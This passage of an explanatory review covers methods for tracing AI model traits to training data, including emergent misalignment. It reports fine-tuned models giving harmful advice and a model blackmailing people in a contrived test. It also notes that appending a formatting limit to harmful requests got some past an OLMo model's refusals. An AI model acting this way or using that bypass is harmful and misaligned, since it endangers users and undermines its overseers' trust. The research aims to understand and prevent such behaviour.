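Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether the top-ranked documents contain the text a model learned from. They chose a property, either a grammatical pattern or a fact, and removed every sentence they could find that contained it. They then trained one GPT-2-type model on the full text and another on the remaining text, starting both from the same parameters. If only the first model handled the property correctly, it had presumably learned it from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should rank those sentences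 highest.

They repeated this with amounts of text from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used three attribution methods, K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity, each with compressed gradients scaled to the same length. To save computation, they scored a sample of 5 million sentences. The table gives the share of the top ten that had the property, for whichever method did best.

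| Property | Example | Share of the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Order of question words | "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?" | At most 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore" | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
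| Facts, general text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% |

The grammar results come from the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. In the two models trained on the most text, removing the sentences lowered accuracy to the level of guessing or below for every pattern except "there" with a quantifier. Removal worked less well for facts. Accuracy on facts that the text supported fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, and just 52 facts in the general text and 261 in Wikipedia counted as known to one model and unknown to the other. The scoring was also strict. A sentence counted as a hit only if it named both entities, but the researchers had removed many sentences that named only one.

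### Subtracting the score for a wrong answer

These figures depend on what Sindlinger and colleagues call the influence contrast:

contrast(z) = score(z, correct sentence) − score(z, incorrect sentence)

In an invented example, the training sentence "The boy hurt his knee playing football" has an influence score of 6 for "The boy hurt himself" and 5.5 for "The boy hurt herself", while "The king blamed himself" scores 3 and 1. Ranking by the correct sentence alone would put the football sentence first because it is about a boy who gets hurt. But it supports both versions almost equally. The contrast, which is the first score minus the second, removes what the two versions have in common and leaves what favors one over the other. It is 0.5 for the football sentence and 2 for the king sentence.

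Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there" sentences, question words and facts, but the contrast was essential for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative. This is probably because a single word like "himself" contributes little to the probability of an otherwise ordinary sentence, so the rest of the sentence determines the ranking.

Grosse and colleagues ranked documents by their influence on the assistant's answer alone. Their list for the shutdown query therefore mixes documents that make a refusal to be switched off more likely with documents that make any answer about experiments, consent and shutdown more likely. The scene with the lonely computer might also make a polite agreement to be switched off more likely. To check this, researchers could score the same documents for an answer in which the assistant consents, and subtract those scores from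 the original ones. For the condolence, they could subtract the scores for an equally fluent reply that ignores the death.

### What the other top sentences contained

Most of the grammatical sentences that were not hits were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, teaches a model to match a pronoun to a boy. The hits were often surface matches. When a query contained a word that needs a negative, such as "anymore", only about 30 percent of the hits relied on a different word of that kind. The figure was 11 percent for "there" sentences and below 3 percent for the other two patterns. Word matching with BM25 recovered the reflexive pronouns perfectly, because "himself" and "herself" are the only words left after subtraction. A high hit rate in this test therefore does not require abstraction.

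For facts, the researchers examined the top ten sentences that K-FAC found in the Wikipedia model. Of these sentences, 66 percent mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of the single mentions may be genuine influences, since a model trained on many sentences about Paris is more likely to give it as an answer. Others look like a side effect of the method. About 22 percent of the top sentences had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to scaling gradients to equal length.

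K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The researchers used one seed and one type of model, and even their larger models were smaller than the smallest in the 2023 study.

Grosse and colleagues report that influence becomes more abstract with scale and is thematic in the 52-billion-parameter model. Sindlinger and colleagues say this when they discuss the limits of their own experiments, but elsewhere they write that Grosse and colleagues found influence to be driven by surface-level features rather than semantic content. That describes the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, and is a little too strong even there, because that model's top documents for simple factual questions often contained the answer. The controlled test therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the 2023 finding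 about large models.

### Disagreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate models that turn text into vectors, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, then used every method to score 1,000 random training documents per model and dataset.

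The rank correlation between gradient methods and text-vector methods was negligible. This is not surprising, because a method that counts shared words doesn't use the model, so its rankings need not match estimates of influence. It is more worrying that gradient methods with and without curvature correction also had a negligible correlation. The random sample may explain part of this, since few of the 1,000 documents may have influenced any given answer, and the order of documents with almost no influence is mostly noise.

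Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods belonged to the same family. The gradient methods with and without curvature correction did well on this test. The researchers conclude that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more even when their full rankings don't correlate.

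That conclusion is doubtful. The regression for each query had a single input, the difference between the two documents' scores under the first method, so it could only keep that method's order or reverse it. If the regressions had usually kept the order, high accuracy would have come with a clearly positive rank correlation. The average correlation was close to zero, so the regressions probably reversed the order for many queries. For those queries, the documents that one method ranked highest would tend to be near the bottom of the other's list.

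The researchers also read some of the closest matches to look for common features. For math and code, methods tended to agree when the examples shared a prompting style or a way of breaking a problem into steps. Under three methods, one of them gradient-based, safety refusals sometimes appeared next to examples about the model's knowledge cutoff. The topics are unrelated, but in both kinds of example the assistant does something other than solve the task. A caring refusal could easily be matched with unrelated examples for the same reason.

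### How errors imitate surface and abstract matches

Each of these problems can push the results in a particular direction.

| Source of error | False impression | How it happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling gradients to equal length | Surface match | Very short texts with one shared name or phrase rise to the top |
| Redundant documents | Surface match | Many documents teach the theme, so each gets a low score |
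| Filtering candidates by shared words | Surface match | Thematic documents drop out before scoring |
| Searching part of the data | Abstract match | A rare document with the same wording is probably missing |
| Excluding documents with influence in a few tokens | Abstract match | The exclusion removes phrase matches |
| Shared format or genre | Abstract match | Readers take a similar layout or tone for a similar attitude |
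| Choosing which matches to print | Either | The examples may not be typical of the list |

A simple case shows the effect of scaling. Suppose that every token in a document contributes a gradient of length 1 in its own direction, and only one token is relevant to the query. The gradient of a document with n tokens then has length √n, and its cosine with the query is 1/√n. A note of 4 tokens scores 0.5 and a report of 400 tokens scores 0.05, although each contains the relevant token once. Similarly, a card that says only "Sorry for your loss" could outrank a long, thoughtful letter. The 2023 scores don't have this problem, because Grosse and colleagues did not scale the gradients and all their sequences had 512 tokens.

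Searching only part of the training data has the opposite effect, because it will probably miss a rare letter but not the many scenes of people caring for each other.

Shared format is harder to detect because readers may mistake it for a shared theme. If advice columns and customer-service logs rank high for a condolence, researchers could check whether the same texts also rank high for a polite reply about a printer. If they do, the theme they seem to share has little to do with care.

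Readers can check some of the examples that Grosse and colleagues chose to print. For the arithmetic problem about clips, they skipped five of the small model's top documents, which only repeated words such as "add", and printed the legal text about elevators. For the large model, they skipped a solution to a trigonometry problem and printed the second-ranked document. The skipped documents show the same difference between the models as the printed ones, so the selection did not create it. For the search algorithm, the selection made the difference look larger. The small model's printed match only repeated letters, but Grosse and colleagues note that its top 100 documents also contained real code that was less closely related to the query in theme.

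### Whether averages are more reliable than single scores

A defender of influence scores can reply that imperfect scores may still be right in aggregate, because random errors rarely put the same theme on a list repeatedly. The large model's top 50 documents for the joke about Canada's prime minister were satire, fake news and parody. If 1 in 100 training documents were of this kind, a random list of 50 would include at least one only about 40 percent of the time, so noise in the scores is a poor explanation for a list full of them.

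The controlled test supports this reply. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the removed sentences had a higher average contrast than the remaining ones for most combinations of pattern, method and amount of text, even where few of the removed sentences were in the top ten. The exceptions were reflexive pronouns under K-FAC and plain gradient similarity, and words that need a negative under plain gradient similarity. Dai and colleagues' grammar experiment also supports it, because removing 60,000 influential sentences together lowered accuracy more than removing similar sentences chosen at random.

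Averages don't always help, however. Li and colleagues also tested a set of 250 examples, 20 of them harmful, and counted how many of the harmful ones appeared in the top 20. The influence methods ranked 10 to 14 percent of them there, compared with 8 percent expected by chance. Averaging also can't remove an error that affects every score in the same direction, such as a bias toward short texts or dialogue.

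Comparing two models with the same method cancels some of these errors, but not those that vary with model size. The difference between the small and large models' lists of influential documents in the 2023 study is therefore better supported than the rank of any one document. For a single condolence, the top document is weak evidence. Counting the thematic matches among several hundred top documents would be more informative, as would doing the same for a reply in the same format that offers no comfort.

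## Tracing an assistant's character to fine-tuning examples

A trait such as kindness or malice can appear in answers that share no wording, so a single answer is a poor query for the trait. The answer's gradient also reflects everything else the answer mentions, and documents that mention the same things can rank above documents that share the trait.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the researchers fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When a user asked how to take revenge on someone, the model recommended a weapon and mentioned identity verification, privacy concerns and free speech laws in passing. The researchers grouped the training examples by content and added up each group's influence on this answer. The top groups included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. None of these three is about malice, though the answer's legal vocabulary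 might explain the first two.

Most research on traits uses fine-tuning data, because a fine-tuning dataset may have only a few thousand examples. Researchers can score all of them, remove the ones that rank highest, and retrain the model to see whether the trait weakens.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied trait of this kind is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 in models fine-tuned to write insecure code, and other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice and several other datasets. A model fine-tuned only on bad career advice may also give harmful answers about medical emergencies, or about what it would do if it ruled the world.

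*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier findings that help explain this. Harmless versions of the same datasets don't have a comparable effect, so the fine-tuning isn't simply weakening the model's earlier training. Models also did not become broadly misaligned when the prompts explained that the insecure code was for educational purposes. This suggests the models learn from what the code implies about whoever wrote it. On one account, fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona that the model already acquired in earlier training.

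Surface matching explains emergent misalignment poorly, because advice about job interviews shares so little wording with advice about swallowed batteries. But these experiments are about how a model loses good conduct, and the examples that make an assistant behave badly don't necessarily tell us much about the ones that made it kind. A few thousand examples may be enough to bring out a persona that took millions of documents to form.

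### Replacing the answer with a concept vector

Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, keeps the influence formula but changes the query. A concept vector v is a direction in the activations of one layer of the model that corresponds to a trait or idea. The activation of the concept on a text x is the dot product of v with the layer's activations a(x, θ). Putting this in place of the answer's log-probability, and leaving out the constant factor 1/N, gives

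score(z) = −∇f(x, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀), where f(x, θ) = vᵀ a(x, θ)

A high score now means that training on z would make the concept more active when the model processes x. For x, the researchers used the fine-tuned model's own answers that an AI judge had rated highest for the trait. They estimated the curvature with EK-FAC.

For the revenge answer, the top groups of training examples now concerned slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, and criminality. This change in content is more informative than the difference in scores. Kowal and colleagues report that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times that of the top group under ordinary influence functions, but that ratio means little because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in log-probability.

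However, researchers can't use this method to tell whether an answer rests on an abstract concept, because they choose the concept in advance. If they searched with a vector for care, the search would favor caring documents even if the model had assembled its condolence entirely from stock phrases. They would first have to show that the answer depends on the vector, for example by suppressing it and checking whether the condolence becomes less likely.

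### From Concept Influence to persona vectors

Kowal and colleagues also show how cheaper methods follow from the formula if some of its terms are dropped. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the layer's activations with respect to the model's parameters. By the chain rule, the concept's gradient is J(x)ᵀv. The gradient of the loss on a training example is J(z)ᵀg(z), where g(z) is the gradient with respect to the layer's activations. (This covers only parameters up to that layer, but later ones cannot affect its activations anyway.) The full score is therefore

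−vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ g(z)

and the simplifications are as follows:

1. Treat the curvature as equal in all directions, so that H becomes the identity matrix: −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g(z).
2. Replace the product of the two Jacobians with the identity as well: −vᵀ g(z).
3. Replace −g(z) with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the answer the model would have given itself: vᵀ [a(training answer) − a(own answer)].
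4. Leave out the model's own answer: vᵀ a(training answer).

The third expression is the projection difference. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 along with persona vectors, their name for concept vectors for character traits, and used it to predict which fine-tuning data would give a model a trait. Kowal and colleagues call the fourth expression the vector filter.

An invented example with a vector for care shows how the vector filter and the projection difference differ. Two training replies each have an activation of 5 along the vector. The model's own reply to the first prompt also has an activation of 5, but its reply to the second has an activation of 1. The vector filter scores both examples 5. The projection difference scores them 0 and 4, because training on a reply as warm as the model's own would teach it nothing more about care.

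These steps discard a lot of information. The product J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how far learning from one text carries over to another, which is what researchers studying generalization want to know. Replacing it with the identity assumes the answer and removes the query text x from the calculation. The third step is more an analogy than a derivation, because the change in activations that would most reduce the loss may not point toward the activations of the training answer. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the scores that take less compute are good enough.

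### Removing examples and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and math solutions with mistakes. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. They fine-tuned a model on a dataset, ranked the examples with each method, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained the model on the rest. An AI judge then scored the model from 0 to 100 for "evil" or for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

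Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting. Training on only the highest-ranked 10 to 20 percent could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

For evil in the Qwen model, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Other results were more mixed. The projection difference was the best method for sycophancy on two of the datasets, and the vector filter worked well for the Llama model. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful math examples, and the projection difference was also less reliable on them. A wrong sum expresses little evil, so its activations may not align with the evil vector even if training on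 it makes the model worse. In the abstract, Kowal and colleagues claim only that their methods perform comparably to influence functions, which is fair given how much the results vary.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence. The vector filter was about 20 times as fast as Concept Influence, even without counting the time needed to estimate the curvature, which only Concept Influence requires.

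The methods were also tested on real data for training assistants, the English part of OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people. Roughly 2 to 3 percent of the collection is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. The result is useful for choosing data, but a difference of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale is a very small change in character.

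### Which bad advice matters most

Half of each dataset in those experiments was harmless, so a method could do well just by telling good examples from bad. Paulo and colleagues set a harder task. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on datasets that contained only bad advice about careers, cars or education, with 5,900 examples in each, and looked for the examples that contributed most to emergent misalignment. Several of these studies use OLMo because its developer publishes its training data. Most developers of open-weight models do not, as Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI, two research groups that work with influence functions, point out.

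To measure misalignment, Paulo and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 44 questions, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it agreed with human values. They counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned. For the attribution query, they combined the gradients of the answers, weighting each by how far its score was above or below the average for the same question. Good and bad answers therefore counted in opposite directions, as in Sindlinger and colleagues' influence contrast.

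They then removed 20 percent of the career advice and retrained, with 12 runs for each condition to average out random variation.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to a classifier | About 47% |

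The classifier was WildGuard, a model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers. It labels bad advice more accurately than influence scores do. In a separate test with half good and half bad advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one with probability 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more, even though fewer of them were bad. Evidently, how harmful an example looks is not the same as how much it changes the model. Paulo and colleagues add that WildGuard's probabilities were never calibrated for grading examples that are all harmful, so a better classifier might close some of the gap.

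Removing bad advice from the training data can make a model worse, and the examples at the bottom of the ranking suggest why. In one, a business analyst who wants to move into sales is told to read about negotiation and practice his pitch on friends, which is reasonable advice. In a highly ranked example, a paralegal who wants to learn programming is told to study outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. Removing the nearly sensible examples leaves a higher proportion of absurd ones.

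This explanation is incomplete. Paulo and colleagues had an AI judge rate the examples for wrongness, potential for harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be moderately more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

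A model trained only on the least influential fifth of the data still became misaligned, though less so. It also gave bad career advice less often, slightly below 80 percent of the time compared with about 95 percent after training on all the data. Some of the influential examples may therefore just teach the narrow task better, and the broader change may follow from that.

The ranking was informative about misalignment over its whole range. When the researchers trained a separate model on each tenth of the data, the model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. Plain gradient similarity worked nearly as well as EK-FAC, although the two methods returned visibly different documents in the 2023 study. EK-FAC's curvature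 correction may matter less when the fine-tuning data contains only one kind of advice.

### Different questions and different models

If emergent misalignment is one general disposition, the same examples should drive it whatever the question. Paulo and colleagues divided their questions into three groups: everyday advice about relationships and money, the model's own views, and dangers such as burning oil or a suspected overdose. Rankings of the examples computed from any one group predicted the effect of training on the other two, and rankings from the matching group did only slightly better.

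This resembles the correlations that Ruis and colleagues found between math problems with a common method, and is some evidence of a shared disposition. But the same pattern would appear if some examples simply change the model more than others do. To rule that out, researchers could check whether the same examples also rank high for something unrelated, such as a model's preference for short sentences.

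The rankings transferred less well between models. For car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, but for careers and education some correlations were negative. Rankings from two runs of the same model with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training can't explain most of the disagreement. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models usually had a weaker effect than filtering it with OLMo's own scores.

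Models in the same family were not more consistently alike in which examples influenced them than models from different families, and this similarity had no simple relationship with size among models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned, apparently by learning from somewhat different examples. The texts that shaped one assistant's character may therefore be a poor guide to those that shaped another's.

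### Preference data

The experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Preference training uses comparisons instead. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a fault in OLMo 2 7B to its preference data. Before DPO, the model refused harmful requests, but afterward it sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Across 120 such requests, the rate of harmful answers was 7.6 percent. The developers introduced this behavior unintentionally when they collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, which produced some pairs in which a harmful answer ranked above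 a refusal.

Their method compares activations in the model from before DPO. For a training pair, they subtract the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. For the behavior, they subtract the activations for a harmless answer from those for a harmful one, and average the result over 150 prompts that trigger the fault. They score a pair by the cosine between the two vectors:

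score(pair) = cos(a(accepted) − a(rejected), a(harmful) − a(harmless))

A high score means that the pair pushes the model in the direction its behavior changed. To check that the direction mattered, the researchers added it to the earlier model's activations. This raised harmful compliance from 0 to 29 percent on requests with a format instruction but had little effect on requests without one.

They then removed or reversed the highest-ranked of the 378,341 pairs and repeated the DPO stage. They compared their method with LESS, a gradient-based method without the full curvature correction, and with an AI judge that rated how much more toxic the accepted answer was. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, which was originally 7.6%.

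| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| AI judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Activations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the activation method cut harmful answers by 63 percent, and reversing them cut harmful answers by 78 percent. Reversing 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful answers by about a third, so some of the 78 percent reduction probably doesn't come from choosing the right pairs. Reversal also lowered scores on a math test from 72.5 to about 68 percent. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, the activation method did worse than both alternatives, so it is not the best at finding the few most important pairs.

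This is good evidence that researchers can trace a lapse in refusing to particular preference data. But refusals are easy to tell apart from harmful answers, and warmth would be harder to isolate. If raters preferred a warmer reply that was also longer and better organized, the difference in activations would reflect all three qualities. Xiao and Aranguri found that the same DPO stage also taught the model to put headings in bold and to answer short greetings at greater length.

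None of these studies traces a caring answer in a preference-trained assistant to the judgments that rewarded it. They also don't trace the scores of a reward model, a separate model that some developers train on human judgments and then use to grade the assistant's answers. A judgment then affects the assistant only through the reward model, so attribution would have to cover the training of both models. Xiao and Aranguri say their method is untested in this setting.

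This omission may matter more for some developers' models than for others. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compared finished Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and found that they behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, cheating on programming tasks and ethical dilemmas. The paper warns against assuming the same of other model families. Anthropic also rewards Claude for how it handles sensitive conversations, so Claude's condolences may owe more to that later stage of training.

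### "Your feelings are valid"

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to find the fine-tuning examples that lead an assistant to tell distressed users that their feelings are valid. Their paper, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, is the closest thing to an attribution study of a caring answer, though it concerns a stock phrase. They took a version of OLMo 3 7B that had finished pretraining and mid-training, an intermediate stage, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples from OLMo's real post-training data. They also studied six other behaviors, including refusals, bold formatting and presenting both sides of an issue.

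Researchers ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, activation-based methods, a classifier trained on activations, and an AI judge that read each document. They then removed the top 10 or 25 percent and retrained the model. For most behaviors, including validating feelings, this reduced the behavior no more than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples, or roughly 50, combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet after 2,500 examples were removed, the model validated feelings as often as before.

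Refusal was the exception. Filtering reduced it, and it did not increase in models fine-tuned only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems. Adding back the examples that the methods had linked to refusal restored it. The other behaviors, including reassuring people, all appeared even after this narrow training, although bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The behavior may be spread so thinly over the fine-tuning data that no subset is responsible for it. Or the model may already have learned an assistant persona, with its whole set of habits, in earlier training, and almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings that persona out. Their evidence on validating feelings gives some support to both. When they gave the mid-trained model the beginning of a suitable answer, it rarely went on to validate the user's feelings, which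 suggests that fine-tuning taught this habit. But filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a model without mid-training, which suggests that mid-training had supplied part of it.

Their methods may also have missed the examples that caused the behavior. To check this, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, which made 18.7 percent of the model's answers misaligned. Removing a random half of the data lowered this to 13.9 percent, and removing the half that EK-FAC ranked highest did little better, at 12.2 percent. The AI judge found nearly all the financial examples, and removing the examples it chose brought misalignment to zero. So EK-FAC's failure on validating feelings is weak evidence about where the behavior came from, and the judge's failure looks more informative. But the judge was instructed to ignore topic and look for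 indirect signs such as deference and hedging, so it may have missed some documents that simply comfort someone. Deleting every example that contains the phrase would be a more direct test.

If the phrase did survive that, it would be hard to argue that the model learned it by surface matching from the fine-tuning data, though it could still have done so in earlier training. Saying "your feelings are valid" to anyone in distress is also a doubtful example of care, since an assistant can say it without attending to what the person needs.

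### Replacing answers instead of removing them

Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) reports a similar difficulty with Gemini 3 Flash and a way around it. The researchers studied three traits: expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. They took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and trained the same base model on answers to them from different teacher models. The model doubted the date and blackmailed people when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but mostly did neither when trained on OLMo's original answers.

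Date confusion came from the 7 percent of prompts for which an answer mentioned a date, and blackmail from the 5 percent for which an answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for the relevant group of prompts and OLMo's for the rest produced the trait, and doing the reverse removed it. But deleting the group from the Gemini data had almost no effect.

The researchers suggest that when the relevant examples are missing, the model learns the trait from related behavior in the remaining ones. The filter may have missed milder versions of the trait, or the model may infer what sort of assistant would have written the other examples. Either way, the trait has redundant support in the training data, so influence scores could be accurate for every document without showing how the assistant acquired the trait.

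The results for distress were different. Distress fell when the researchers changed the prompts, but it depended little on which model had written the answers. An emotional trait can therefore have a different kind of origin from a factual confusion in the same model, so results for one may not apply to the other. To test the condolence, researchers could keep every message from a distressed user and replace only the replies with accurate, cold ones from another model. If the assistant still comforted people after training on this data, its comfort would have to come from something other than the original replies.

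## Whether changing the documents changes the trait

An influential document may share a theme with an answer without having taught the model to answer that way. Researchers can test whether such documents produce the trait by training models on documents chosen for their theme and checking whether it appears. They can also train on documents with no visible connection to the trait to see whether those produce it too.

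### Villains on the web

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the web text behind emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on medical, legal and computer security questions. For each subject, they trained one version of a model on subtly harmful answers and another on harmless ones. The versions trained on harmful answers then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17 to 35 percent of the time, while the others almost never did.

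To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into many thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They ran both versions on the same 44 prompts and calculated, for each feature,

shift = average activation in the harmful version − average activation in the harmless version

Both versions had studied the same subject, so changes due to the subject alone should cancel out.

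Most of the features that shifted the most had no obvious connection to misalignment. But in all four models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), and weakened features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. The weakening of empathetic language is the result most relevant to the condolence, since it suggests that caring replies share something that harmful training can suppress. This evidence is thin because the feature descriptions are machine-generated, and a feature described as "empathetic language" might respond to phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that" whether or not anyone needs comfort.

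Vetter and colleagues then tested about 30 features per model by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. About a fifth of the features made a harmless version of the model misaligned while its answers stayed coherent. The strongest one, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. It raised misalignment to 62 percent, compared with 35 percent from fine-tuning. The strongest feature in Qwen reached only 16 percent. Features picked at random from the same lists had almost no effect.

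Steering also reduced misalignment. Strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty in Gemma 2 cut misalignment after the medical fine-tuning from 27.5 to 1.25 percent. It is odd that a feature for polite hedging would have this effect. Either the feature's description is too narrow, or a way of speaking and a type of character are hard to separate inside the model.

The researchers ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the harmful features, to find out where those features might have come from. The top documents included fiction and fan pages about villains, and texts about domination and coercive control. For the sarcasm features, the top documents were mocking, cynical writing on widely varying subjects. These matches are abstract, but some of the documents share only a theme with the misaligned answers. For example, the texts about domination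 included first-person accounts by people who had experienced abuse and were presumably not endorsing it.

This search can't show which training data caused the models to misbehave. The developers have not disclosed that data, so the search used a million documents from a public corpus instead. It also ranked documents by how strongly they activated a feature, which shows what the feature responds to once the model is trained. A feature can activate on a villain in a story that was not in the training data, so a document can rank first without having contributed to the feature.

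### The same content in two formats

The researchers next fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. For three of the features, they took the 50,000 top-ranked documents, filtered them for quality and misaligned content, and had a model write a user prompt for each document to answer. They kept the 1,000 best pairs and made two versions of them. In one, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

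| Training data | Misaligned answers, Gemma 2 9B | Misaligned answers, Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaned human documents | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on the same documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

These results are for one learning rate. The cleaned human documents made 73 percent of Gemma 2's answers and 32 percent of Gemma 3's incoherent, so even the low misalignment rates from these documents are not clear evidence of misalignment. Raw documents did worse, and the models often produced something like a web page instead of an answer.

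The theme of the documents did matter. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with pairs based on the selected documents as with pairs based on random ones. The effect also carried over between models, with Gemma 2 reaching 10.8 percent when Vetter and colleagues trained it on pairs based on documents they had found with Gemma 3's feature. But the right theme wasn't enough without the new wording and structure. The experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of phrasing typical of language models, because nobody wrote the answers by hand. GPT-4o-mini may also have changed the content, for example by turning a story about a tyrant into advice a tyrant would give.

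Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that synthetic data would then identify that persona efficiently without adding new content. If so, the failure of the human documents is weak evidence about pretraining, where a model is trained on vast numbers of ordinary documents and has not yet learned conversational habits that they could disrupt. Even if fine-tuning an assistant on scenes like the nurse scene only made it write like a novelist, that scene could have helped form a concept of care during pretraining.

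### Blocking a persona during fine-tuning

If harmful fine-tuning draws on a persona the model already has, blocking that persona should prevent the broader misalignment. Nadaf (July 2026) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

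From such differences, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions, called a subspace, for each of four domains. The four persona subspaces overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones would. Subspaces for writing style overlapped with one another even more. But about 82 percent of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace, so the persona was not just a writing style.

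Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the subspace from its activations:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and the columns of U are the directions in the subspace. The subtraction leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged. Removing the persona subspace reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona subspace to a model without harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time, while adding a random direction produced none.

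This is stronger evidence than a list of villain stories, because Nadaf intervened on the representation itself. But on the narrow task, where the model was being trained to give bad advice, its rate of doing so also fell from about 90 percent to zero. The intervention may therefore have removed both the narrow and the broad behavior by removing the model's ability to portray any reckless adviser. Nadaf also extracted the subspace from a model that already had assistant training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the persona came from pretraining.

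### The same code as course material

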